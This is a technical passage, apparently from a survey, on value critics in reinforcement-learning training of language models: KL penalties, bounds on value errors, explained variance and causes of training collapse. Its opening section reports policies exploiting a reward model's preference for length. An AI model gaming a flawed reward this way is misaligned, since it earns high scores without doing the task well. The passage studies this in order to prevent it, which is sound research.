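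| Method | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 83.6% | 48.1% | 39.1% | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| PPO | 88.2% | 81.4% | 52.4% | 48.1% | 40.1% |
| PPO with a modified reward model | 85.5% | 81.0% | 55.5% | 49.8% | 47.7% |
| PPO with a modified critic | 88.1% | 88.1% | 85.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% |

PPO declined roughly 50 steps later than GRPO but ended almost as low. Responses grew much longer with both methods, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapse largely to policies exploiting the reward model's preference for length.

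The modified critic did far better. It had to compress its representation of the response, discarding details that didn't help it predict the reward, and extra training losses kept it sensitive to the meaning of the text. If it worked as intended, it helped by failing to learn part of what the reward model wrongly rewarded, rather than by predicting the proxy reward more accurately. Its errors then partly offset the reward model's. This offset requires bootstrapping, because at λ = 1 the expected gradient doesn't depend on the critic, and it can't be complete, because the last token's advantage always includes the actual score. The result comes from one private dataset, so it justifies studying such critics further but not yet relying on them.

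*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, compared more methods on a similar task and stopped training early because some of them deteriorated so badly. The starting model scored 86.3%. PPO ended at 85.2%, Dr. GRPO at 56.4% and GRPO at 28.8%. But REINFORCE++, which also has no critic, scored 83.9%, so the lack of a critic can't by itself explain why GRPO and Dr. GRPO collapsed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes, which could explain why it scored lower than Dr. GRPO, but the study didn't test this.

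Both studies also trained models on mathematics with unreliable labels, taking the most common of several model answers as correct. The critic had no consistent advantage in these tests. In the *VRPO* experiments, a weaker 7-billion-parameter model averaged 20.6% across seven benchmarks after PPO, which uses a critic, compared with 14.4% after GRPO and 23.7% after Dr. GRPO, which do not. A stronger 8-billion-parameter model averaged 34.6%, 35.2% and 36.6%, respectively. An ordinary critic may delay the damage from a flawed reward on some tasks, but these comparisons provide no evidence that it would prevent that damage.

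## How does the strength of the KL penalty interact with value accuracy?

A stronger KL penalty makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the critic's values, as well as to errors in the reward. A critic's error can give a token a false advantage, such as the 0.13 in the example with 20 overrated tokens. If the error persisted, the KL-regularised optimum would multiply the token's odds by exp(0.13/β), which is 1.14 when β = 1 and 3.7 when β = 0.1.

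### Values that include the penalty

With a KL penalty, the value of a prefix should count the penalties for the tokens still to come as well as the final score. The best penalised value that any policy can get from a prefix s is

V⋆(s) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β) | s]

where the average is over the reference policy's ways of finishing s. For a prompt with no response yet, this is β log Z(x), the maximum of the training objective.

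When β is large, V⋆ is close to the reference's average score. As β approaches zero, V⋆ approaches the highest score the reference can reach. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference completes a given prefix correctly 1% of the time. V⋆ is then 0.017 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 0.1, because a weaker penalty subtracts less for favouring the rare correct continuations.

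Let Q⋆(s, y) be the value after adding token y to s, which for plain text is V⋆ of the longer prefix, or the score itself if y is the last token. Working backwards from the end of the response, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive the optimal choice of each token:

π⋆(y | s) = π_ref(y | s) exp([Q⋆(s, y) − V⋆(s)]/β)

This is the earlier formula for π⋆ applied to one token at a time. In the three-response example with β = 1, V⋆ is 0.52 at the prompt and 1.19 after the opening that B and C share. The opening's probability is therefore multiplied by exp(1.19 − 0.52), or about 1.95, and rises from 0.30 to 0.59, which is the combined probability of B and C at the optimum.

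### What PPO's critic has to predict

PPO's critic estimates the value of the current policy, not the best one. When the KL penalty is part of the reward, the critic must predict the score minus the penalties, which *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) calls the KL-regularised return. The remaining penalties depend on how far the policy has drifted from the reference model and how much text it has left to generate.

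Suppose the policy writes 1,000 tokens per response, has drifted by 0.05 nats per token, and trains with β = 0.05. The expected penalty for a whole response is 2.5. If the score is between 0 and 1, the value is between −2.5 and −1.5 at the start of the response and between −1.25 and −0.25 halfway through. If the drift doubles, the starting value falls by another 2.5 even if the policy's success rate hasn't changed. A critic that can only output values from 0 to 1 can't represent any of these values.

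A single response can also have a return above the maximum score. If the policy is 55 times less likely than the reference to give a particular correct response, that response's penalty is negative and its return is about 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2.

These complications disappear at the exact optimum, because r − β log(π⋆/π_ref) equals V⋆(x) for every response, and V⋆ stays within the reward's range. In the three-response example with β = 1, A, B and C all have a return of 0.52. But during a real run the policy is away from the optimum, and the critic's target changes as the policy drifts.

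If the policy drifts faster than the critic learns, the critic underestimates future KL penalties and so overrates unfinished responses. Suppose it overrates each of the next 100 prefixes by 0.2. With λ = 0.95, the error formula for GAE then gives continuing a false advantage of about 0.2 over stopping. The formula, rather than an experiment, therefore predicts that this would encourage longer responses, the opposite of what happened when a critic underrated unfinished text.

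Moving the KL penalty into the loss, as GRPO does, would keep the critic's target within the reward's range, but neither the K1 nor the K3 estimator gives the correct gradient when used in the loss.

### What a value error costs

The earlier proof that π⋆ is optimal also gives the exact loss from using any other policy:

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π⋆)

Now suppose that a value model's estimate Q̂ is within ε of Q⋆ for every token at every prefix, and that a policy π̂ uses Q̂ in place of Q⋆ in the formula for the optimal token probabilities. With e = Q̂ − Q⋆, the policy π̂ multiplies each of π⋆'s token probabilities by exp(e/β) and rescales them. The divergence at one prefix is then

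KL(π̂‖π⋆) = log E_π̂[exp((ē − e)/β)]

where ē is the average of e under π̂. The exponent averages zero and its possible values span at most 2ε/β. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables, limits the right-hand side to one eighth of the square of that span, or ε²/(2β²). Adding up H tokens and multiplying by β gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ Hε²/(2β)

For ε = 0.05 and H = 1,000, the limit on the loss is 12.5 when β = 0.1 and 1.25 when β = 1. Neither limit is useful for a reward between 0 and 1, because the loss is at most 1 even if the reference policy is left untrained. The value model would have to be accurate to within 0.0045 at β = 0.1, or 0.014 at β = 1, to guarantee a loss below 0.1 at this length.

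The bound on the loss does not grow indefinitely as β shrinks, because the loss also cannot exceed 2ε per token at any β. For 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.05, however, this still allows a total loss of 100. A weak penalty magnifies value errors, and long responses need a tighter bound than the sum of the worst cases at each token.

The limit is proportional to the square of the error, so halving ε cuts it to a quarter. Zhao and colleagues use a similar bound for value estimates that are never too low, in which the loss at each token is at most the squared error, averaged over the policy's own responses, divided by β. They use this bound to design an algorithm whose total shortfall over T episodes grows with log T, whereas earlier guarantees grew with √T.

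The full result is weaker for long responses because a bootstrapping algorithm directly controls only the mismatch between each prediction and the next. These mismatches can accumulate into a much larger value error, which adds a factor of H² to the bound.

### Steering generation with a value model

Value-guided generation puts the formula for π⋆ to use without any training of the policy. At each step, the reference model proposes probabilities for the next token, and a value model reweights them. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse this with

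W(s) = E_ref[exp(r/β) | s] = exp(V⋆(s)/β)

Sampling each token y with probability proportional to π_ref(y | s) times W of the prefix s extended by y produces exactly π⋆. If W is approximate, small errors can compound across tokens.

In one of their examples, the only tokens are 0 and 1, the reference chooses each half the time, and the reward is the share of 1s. The KL penalty coefficient β is 1/H, where H is the response length in tokens. The optimal policy writes a 1 about 73% of the time. The value model returns the exact value of the prefix without its last token. For a response of 1,000 tokens, no prediction is off by more than about 0.0006, since a single token contributes only 0.001 to the reward. But the model gives the same value to both possible next tokens, so generation follows the reference exactly, and the penalised reward is 0.12 below the optimum. The general bound on this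 loss is 0.19, so it isn't very pessimistic here.

Errors also compound when they are not delayed. Suppose the model must choose between two equally good tokens at every step, and W is 10% too high for prefixes that end in the first, so the model chooses the first token 52.4% of the time. This bias is hard to notice in any one choice, but the divergence from π⋆ is 1.1 nats after 1,000 tokens and 11 nats after 10,000.

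Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, lets the generator delete tokens. At each step, it leaves the current prefix s unchanged with probability one half. Otherwise it either adds a token y, with weight π_ref(y | s) times the estimated W of the longer prefix, or deletes the last token, with weight equal to the estimated W of s. In the delayed example, the value model's estimates don't indicate which token to add, but one step later they reflect the token just added. When the generator moves, it deletes the last token about 65% of the time if that token is a 0 and about 41% of the time if it is a 1.

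If VGB uses the exact score for finished responses, in the long run it visits each one in proportion to its probability under π⋆, even if the intermediate values are wrong. Those errors only slow it down. The number of steps in a run grows with H² and with the fourth power of the largest factor by which W is wrong. Only about one run in H ends on a finished response, so the total number of steps needed to get one grows with H³.

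A value error of ε changes W by a factor of exp(ε/β), and so changes W⁴ by a factor of exp(4ε/β). With ε = 0.05, this multiplies the number of steps by 1.2 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.1 and by nearly 500 million at β = 0.01. Backtracking can correct value errors, but it takes many more steps when the penalty is weak.

The experiments used short outputs and stopped as soon as the generator reached a finished response. In one, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. The error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70 with backtracking and 92 without, but their variety was about the same. In another, the model wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e", and GPT-4o-mini rated the sentences written with backtracking as more coherent. Backtracking generally needed more computation.

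Errors don't compound in this way if the value model is consistent, meaning that its predictions are the exact values for some other reward. Guided generation then produces the exact optimum for that other reward. If the two rewards never differ by more than ε, applying the Hoeffding argument once to the whole response shows that the loss is at most ε²/(2β). For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that is 0.0125, a thousandth of the earlier limit for 1,000 tokens. Fitting a critic by regression doesn't ensure that it is consistent. Values defined by a policy's own probabilities are always consistent, and Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why such values have guided generation better in earlier work.

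### Reading values from the policy

Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal token probabilities gives

β log[π⋆(y | s)/π_ref(y | s)] = Q⋆(s, y) − V⋆(s)

At the optimum, the log-ratio between the policy and the reference is the token's penalised advantage divided by β. Several training methods use this relation to get values from the policy itself.

KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), from Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, keeps a value output V on the policy network and defines

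Q(s, y) = β log[π(y | s)/π_ref(y | s)] + V(s)

KLQ fits Q to a GAE-style mixture of observed rewards and later predictions. It has no separate policy loss, because changing Q changes the policy. Brown and colleagues prove that these updates match those of a modified PPO that penalises distance from the previous policy instead of clipping. KLQ is therefore closer to PPO than it appears from its loss, and it still bootstraps from learned values.

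KLQ and PPO reached about the same reward at the same KL divergence when used to train policies with 1 billion parameters on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength tested, but it judged responses to only 32 prompts per dataset, so the uncertainty intervals are wide. The settings came from a PPO implementation, which may have put KLQ at a disadvantage.

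Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation (TBRM), from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, has no value output. It minimises one squared error per response:

( log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + v(x) − r(x, y)/β )²

Here v(x) is V⋆(x)/β, which the method computes from the policy's raw outputs for the first token. The bracketed expression sums the mismatches between successive values along the response, so mismatches with opposite signs can cancel.

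This leads to a guarantee that doesn't add up the worst case at every token. The loss J(π⋆) − J(π) is at most 2β times the absolute value of the bracket's average over responses from π or from π⋆, whichever value is larger. If that value is 0.05/β, the loss is at most 0.1 at any length and any β. The average over π⋆ is hard to bound because training may never have sampled the responses π⋆ would give. The complete guarantee therefore also depends on how well the data cover the policies the model can represent, and it weakens with length.

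Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 mathematics problems with β = 0.002 and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM scored about a point higher in each comparison, and with one response per prompt it used a third less memory than PPO. At such a small β, the per-token bound would give no useful guarantee. The successful runs suggest that the bound's worst case is uncommon, at least on these problems.

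### Estimating V⋆ from reference samples

V⋆(x) is an average over the reference policy's responses, so developers can estimate it before training starts. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this in a method called A*-PO. They sample eight reference responses to each prompt and compute

V̂(x) = β log[(1/8) Σᵢ exp(rᵢ/β)]

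During training, the policy writes one response per prompt and minimises

( β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y) + V̂(x) )²

The estimate never needs updating, because V⋆ depends on the reference, not the current policy. But it can be inaccurate on hard problems. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight responses fail in 92% of cases, and the estimate is then zero at any β. The method's theoretical guarantee therefore requires the reference to solve every problem with some minimum probability.

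Brantley and colleagues use β = 1/2 to estimate V⋆ and β = 0.001 to train, so V̂ isn't the value of the objective they optimise. Suppose one of the eight responses is correct. If they used β = 0.001 for both, V̂ would be 0.998, so a correct response would get an advantage of only 0.002 and a wrong one −0.998. With β = 1/2, V̂ is 0.29, and the advantages are 0.71 and −0.29.

The mismatch matters less than it seems to, because V̂(x) multiplies ∇log π in the gradient of the loss, and ∇log π averages zero over the policy's own responses. For the first update on each batch, V̂ therefore affects only the noise, and the expected gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, with K1 in the reward. An error in V̂ can bias the update only after the policy has moved away from the one that generated the responses.

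A*-PO's main advantage over PPO and GRPO is shorter training time. On competition mathematics, training a 7-billion-parameter model took 11 hours with A*-PO instead of about 20, and the final policy was closer to the reference policy than with PPO or GRPO. The model scored 76.2% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO. Smaller models also trained faster with A*-PO, but their accuracy did not clearly differ between methods. In a test with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, average accuracy was 21.6% for A*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO.

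### VIMPO and noisy rewards

VIMPO, from Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, gets an advantage for every token without a critic. It takes the log-ratio of the sampled token and subtracts the average log-ratio at that prefix:

Â(s, y) = β log[π(y | s)/π_ref(y | s)] − β KL(π‖π_ref at s)

One loss pushes the sum of these advantages over a response towards the response's score minus its group's average score. A second, PPO-style loss then uses the advantages to update the policy. The underlying value is the expected score without future KL penalties, so it stays within the reward's range. The drawback is that VIMPO's target policy is not generally π⋆, which takes those penalties into account.

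Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics using VIMPO with β = 0.0005 and GRPO without a KL penalty. With correct rewards, VIMPO averaged 39.5% over four benchmarks and GRPO averaged 37.4%. When they reversed each reward with a probability of 25%, VIMPO averaged 35.9% and GRPO averaged 32.2% after 200 steps.

They suggest that VIMPO is less sensitive to noise because no wrong label directly scales the policy update. The experiment doesn't settle this. The results with correct rewards come from the end of full training, not from step 200, so the scores don't show how much accuracy each method lost to noise. VIMPO also learned faster with correct rewards in the later part of training, and each result comes from a single run. The errors were also random, and random errors did little lasting damage in the verifier experiments. A systematic error would enter VIMPO's advantages through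 the first loss, and nobody has tested how the method responds to one.

### Anchoring the penalty at the data-generating policy

In asynchronous training, an older policy μ has usually written the responses, and a critic would have to estimate the values of a policy that training has already left behind. KLPO, which Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proposes for this setting, measures the KL penalty from μ instead of from the original reference. The best next-token policy then satisfies

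β log[π(y | s)/μ(y | s)] = A(s, y) − c(s)

where A is the advantage under μ and c(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. KLPO fits this equation by least squares. The unknown c(s) becomes β KL(μ‖π) at that prefix, which the two policies' next-token probabilities determine.

The advantage would normally need a critic, but KLPO replaces it with the response's final score. The score equals the advantage plus the value of the prefix plus noise from the later tokens, and that noise averages zero. To remove the prefix value as well, the method must multiply the score by something that averages zero under μ. The usual ∇log π averages zero only over the current policy's own samples, so KLPO subtracts its average under μ. Each token then contributes

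( r − β log[π(y | s)/μ(y | s)] ) · ( ∇log π(y | s) − E_μ[∇log π] )

to the update. One response per prompt is enough, and the gradient remains correct on average when tools return random outputs. An extra token sampled from μ at each position can stand in for the exact average. With no value model there is no value error to magnify, but the update carries all the noise of the final score unless developers subtract a baseline. Zhang proves these properties and leaves large-scale tests to later work.

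*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also measures the KL penalty relative to the policy that generates the responses, but uses the closed-form V⋆ for whole responses. The accuracy of V⋆ matters more here than in A*-PO because an error adds a multiple of the average of ∇log π to the gradient, and this average is no longer zero when the data come from an older policy.

Neither method limits the total drift from where training began, and nor does resetting the reference. Developers who want the guarantees about wrong rewards would have to add a second penalty towards a fixed reference.

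## How accurate are critics for language models?

The harm a critic does depends on the size of its errors. With language models, researchers can measure these errors directly, because they can restart the policy from the same prefix any number of times.

### Checking a critic with sampled continuations

To check a critic's prediction, researchers give the policy the prompt and the unfinished response and sample K continuations, which have to come from the current policy. They then score each continuation and average the scores. If 96 of 128 continuations reach the correct answer, the value is about 0.75, and a critic that predicted 0.40 was 0.35 too low.

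The average is itself uncertain. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a true value of p, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/K)

At p = 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.125 for 16 continuations, 0.044 for 128 and 0.031 for 256. The difference between two such averages is noisier by a factor of about √2. Even 128 continuations per prefix therefore can't reliably show which of two prefixes is better if their values are 0.50 and 0.53.

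### Explained variance

Sampling continuations is expensive, so training software usually reports a cheaper measure, the explained variance. If G is the critic's training target and V is its prediction,

EV = 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G)

An explained variance of 1 means that the predictions match the target, apart from any constant offset. A critic that always predicts the same number scores 0, and one whose predictions are worse than that scores below 0.

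An exact critic can have an explained variance well below 1 when the target is the observed reward, because the outcome of a single response is partly luck. Suppose half of all prefixes have a value of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The rewards then have a variance of 0.25 and the values a variance of 0.09, so an exact critic has an explained variance of 0.36. The same critic scores 1 when measured against the values themselves, which requires sampled continuations.

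The measure is most misleading when the target contains the critic's own predictions. Many implementations use the GAE advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction as the target. For a prefix with n more tokens to come after the next one, this works out as

Gₜ = λⁿ r + (1 − λ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V(sₜ₊ₙ)]

where r is the final score. With λ = 0.99 and n = 500, the final score has a weight of 0.7%, and the critic's later predictions make up the rest.

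Suppose a useless critic predicts 0.3 throughout some responses and 0.7 throughout the others, chosen at random, and half the responses in each group are correct. At that point in the response, its explained variance is above 0.999 against the bootstrapped target but −0.16 against the observed rewards. The bootstrapped target is computed partly from the critic's own predictions, which also explains why Qi and colleagues saw explained variance approach 1 while training was unstable. The measure became informative again once they used only the final reward as the critic's target.

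### High explained variance with poor ranking

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, compared the predictions of PPO's critic with values estimated from 256 sampled continuations of each reasoning step. Their largest policy was DeepSeekMath 7B, which they trained on competition mathematics. The critic's explained variance against these estimates was 0.7 to 0.9 across tasks, which suggests it was well trained. But the share of its predictions within 0.05 of the estimated value started low and only reached 65%. It also rated some nearly hopeless prefixes highly and some promising ones poorly.

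The critic was worse at comparing alternatives. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps from the same point about as often as chance, and it improved only slightly later. Its errors also grew towards the end of the response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had partly memorised the early steps, which resemble its training data, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later ones.

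A critic can explain most of the variance in values and still rank steps almost at random, because values can vary much more between problems than between steps. Suppose values have a standard deviation of 0.4 across problems, and alternative next steps within a problem add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. A critic that predicts each problem's average value correctly but can't distinguish the steps explains 94% of the variance and ranks the steps at random. Real steps often differ even less, since most of the steps Kazemnejad and colleagues examined barely changed the chance of success.

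Their method, VinePPO, drops the critic and samples nine continuations from each step during training. A step's advantage is the average score of continuations sampled after it minus the average score of those sampled before it. This estimate is unbiased even with one continuation. Each iteration took almost twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter policy and nearly five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy on competition mathematics in about two-thirds of the time PPO took for the larger policy and one-third for the smaller.

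The VinePPO paper attributes the whole improvement over PPO to better value estimates, but the two methods also differ in how much the advantage relies on those estimates. The PPO runs used λ = 1, which keeps the final score in every advantage, while VinePPO replaces that score with a difference between two averages.

### Flat predictions where values jump

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* examined how a critic's predictions change within a response. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics problems. They estimated values at every 5% of the length of 64 responses by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point. These estimates often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while most of the critic's predicted changes were near zero and some were in the wrong direction. As training continued, the critic got better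 at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

The paper calls this value flattening and gives two causes. The first is that the critic's target is the same final score r at every token. If vₜ is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction over the T tokens, the loss for one response is

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − r)² = (v̄ − r)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

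The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so constant predictions have a lower loss than varied ones with the same average. For a correct response, predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a loss of 0.31, while three predictions of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over enough responses, the loss is still lowest at the true values rather than at flat predictions, because variation that predicts the outcome reduces the first term by more than it increases the variance term. The variance term should therefore do the most harm when the critic has too little data or capacity to learn which changes are real.

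The second cause is that neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text. The critic represents them in nearly the same way, and they produce nearly the same gradients. Training on every token therefore repeats similar updates, which can pull the predictions together. Flattening also appeared in FrozenLake, a small grid game, where the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the researchers enlarged the grid without changing the training settings.

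Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in a response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and adds a fourth at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic's squared error, measured after removing each response's average, fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. The critic was trained at these same points, so the figures may overstate the improvement elsewhere. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

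Training at three random points should also weaken both causes, but accuracy was 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, so the explanation fits this result poorly. Reliably including a point near the end of the response may also matter. Without the extra point at 95%, accuracy was 44.1%, and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1% to 18%.

### Late separation and the direction of change

In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted a critic's predictions along correct and incorrect responses to ten randomly chosen mathematics problems. The curves for correct and incorrect responses usually overlapped until the last few tokens. The researchers conclude that the critic relies on cues near the answer and gives little useful credit to the earlier reasoning.

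Late separation is not necessarily an error, because the outcome may have been undecided until then. The researchers didn't sample continuations to find out. However, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* found jumps in sampled value in the middle of responses, which makes it more likely that the critic was wrong.

SPPO avoids the problem by predicting the final score from the prompt alone. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, the final score minus that prediction. On 200 held-out prompts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the success rate over 64 responses. They also varied too little, from about 0.5 for prompts the policy almost never solved to 0.8 for those it almost always solved. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 58.1% on five benchmarks with SPPO, compared with 56.4% with PPO. With a critic of only 1.5 billion parameters, SPPO averaged 58.6%.

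In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics at least predict the direction in which the value changes. They compared PPO with their own method at five stages of training Qwen3-8B-Base, sampling 5.9 million continuations in total. Where the sampled value changed between neighbouring points in a response, PPO's critic predicted the right direction 50.3% of the time at step 100 and 45.9% at step 500. Some of the sampled changes are noise, so even an exact critic would score below 100%. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, an ordinary critic was right only 51.2% of the time on changes larger than one standard error.

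TPPO's critic outputs the change in the log-odds of success at each token and adds up these changes to get the value. In the fixed-policy test, the critic got the direction right 53.9% of the time. Training with it raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.5% to 45.9%.

Better tracking may not explain all of this gain, because the improvement in direction was small and the main runs used λ = 1. TPPO's critic also can't predict values outside the range 0 to 1, unlike the ordinary critic it replaced. An ordinary critic with the same limits and loss function beat standard PPO but not TPPO, so the limits and the new loss probably account for part of the gain.

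The researchers also report that the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with those from sampled values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. This is weak evidence of better credit assignment within a response, because when the reward is 0 or 1 and λ = 1, any critic whose predictions are strictly between 0 and 1 gives every token of a correct response a positive advantage and every token of a wrong response a negative one.

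### Critics that reason before estimating

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors at every size, though results varied sharply between random seeds. They trained the critics to predict the success of a frozen policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, using ten seeds for each size. The test set had 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, with 16 continuations per prefix.

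Shan and colleagues argue that critics are inaccurate partly because an ordinary critic computes its estimate in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some value functions require more sequential steps than any such pass can perform. However, the proof uses specially constructed tasks and doesn't show that judging a half-finished mathematics solution also requires too many steps.

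For each segment of about 120 tokens, the generative critic writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by ten. The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and its recent success rate. Training starts with examples of reasoning from GPT-5, then uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where v is the critic's estimate and r is the observed score.

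The generative critics had lower errors than ordinary ones at every size. Their errors also fell steadily as size increased and varied less between seeds. The table compares the two kinds of critic on problems like those in training, on three other benchmarks, and on picking the best of several candidate segments.

| Test | Ordinary critic | Generative critic | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error, training distribution | 0.067 | 0.053 | – |
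| Mean squared error, MATH500 | 0.131 | 0.080 | – |
| Mean squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 | – |
| Mean squared error, GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 | – |
| Picks the best of 2 | 60.4% | 71.1% | 50% |
| Picks the best of 4 | 38.8% | 49.2% | 25% |
| Picks the best of 8 | 20.4% | 33.2% | 12.5% |

Even the generative critic makes large errors, with a mean squared error of 0.053, or a typical error of 0.23. Noise from using only 16 continuations accounts for at most 0.016 of the mean squared error, so the typical error would still be at least 0.19 without it. The ordinary critic ranked candidates better than chance, which the critic in the VinePPO study did not do for most of its training. One possible reason is that Shan and colleagues' critic learned to evaluate a fixed policy.

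Reasoning ability alone doesn't make a model an accurate critic. Given the same prompt, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 not having learned what this policy can do. Leaving the information about the policy out of the prompt raised the trained critic's error to 0.058.

The generative critic improved policy training only slightly. After 200 steps, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% for PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic, and 50.2% for GRPO. Two more PPO runs scored 51.2% and 50.9%, so the generative critic's lead over PPO's average is about one point, and it comes from a single run. These runs used λ = 1, so they don't measure how much more a better critic would help if the advantages used its later predictions.

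Shan and colleagues estimate that the generative critic needs 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. They estimate that VinePPO, with four continuations per segment, needs 4.3 times as much as PPO. Longer segments would reduce the generative critic's computation but give the policy less detailed credit.

### The accuracy needed for each use

A critic needs the least accuracy for reducing noise. With λ = 1, the advantage is r − V, and its variance is lower than with a constant baseline whenever the critic's explained variance against the observed rewards is positive. *EVPO* (2026) likewise found that the sign of explained variance predicts whether a critic helps or hurts. The critic doesn't need to follow changes within a response, which may be why SPPO's rough predictions from the prompt were accurate enough to be useful.

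A more accurate critic can still improve training. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave critics information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or other responses to the same prompt. In all four experiments, which used λ = 1, training reward was higher than with an ordinary critic. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic was given the solved grid. They attribute the gains to less noisy updates, since the extra information doesn't change the expected gradient.

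A critic can rank prefixes reliably only if its errors are small compared with the differences between the prefixes' values. If two values differ by d and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the critic ranks them correctly with probability Φ(d/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For values that differ by 0.1, a critic with a standard deviation of 0.19 gets the order right only 64% of the time, and 90% reliability requires a standard deviation of about 0.055. But an error that affects both prefixes equally cancels out, so a critic can misjudge a problem's difficulty and still rank the possible next steps well. Explained variance doesn't show how well a critic ranks prefixes, so developers need to test ranking directly.

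Critics need to be most accurate when their predictions replace observed rewards, because their errors then bias the update instead of only adding noise. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained agents to use tools and credited each segment of a response with the critic's prediction after the segment minus its prediction before it. Explained variance on held-out outcomes rose from 0.52 after the critic's initial training to 0.79 at the end for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.48 to 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter one. With both models, the method overtook a PPO baseline around when explained variance passed 0.60, near step 100 for the larger model and step 150 for the smaller.

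Two crossings in one set-up don't establish 0.60 as a general threshold. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked a critic with an explained variance of at least 0.7, and it still ranked next steps at close to chance. A segment that includes a tool call may change the chance of success more than a typical step in a mathematics solution, which would make its effect easier to predict. Before replacing rewards with a critic's predictions, developers would therefore need to compare the changes it predicts with those estimated from sampled continuations on their own task.

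## Why does critic-based training collapse, and what prevents it?

Many runs with a critic collapse, meaning that the reward drops sharply and often never recovers. An inaccurate critic doesn't necessarily cause this, because with λ = 1 its errors only add noise. Researchers have traced some collapses to how the critic is initialised and what it is trained on, and others to parts of PPO that have little to do with the critic.

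### A critic that starts as a reward model

In the VC-PPO study, Yuan and colleagues initialised the critic from a reward model, and this critic led the policy to end its responses early. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, scored only 5.6% on AIME problems.

That critic underrated unfinished text because the reward model had learned to score only finished responses. Without a KL penalty, the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, so a correct critic's predictions do not rise or fall on average over a response. Predictions that climb steadily from the first token to the last are a warning sign, and developers can check for this before training the policy.

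Critic pretraining removes this bias. Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic to predict their final scores. The loss fell quickly and then slowly. They interpret the quick phase as learning the range of the scores and the slow phase as learning which tokens matter. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150, possibly because the critic overfitted in the longest run. With a pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed.

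### How the final reward fades

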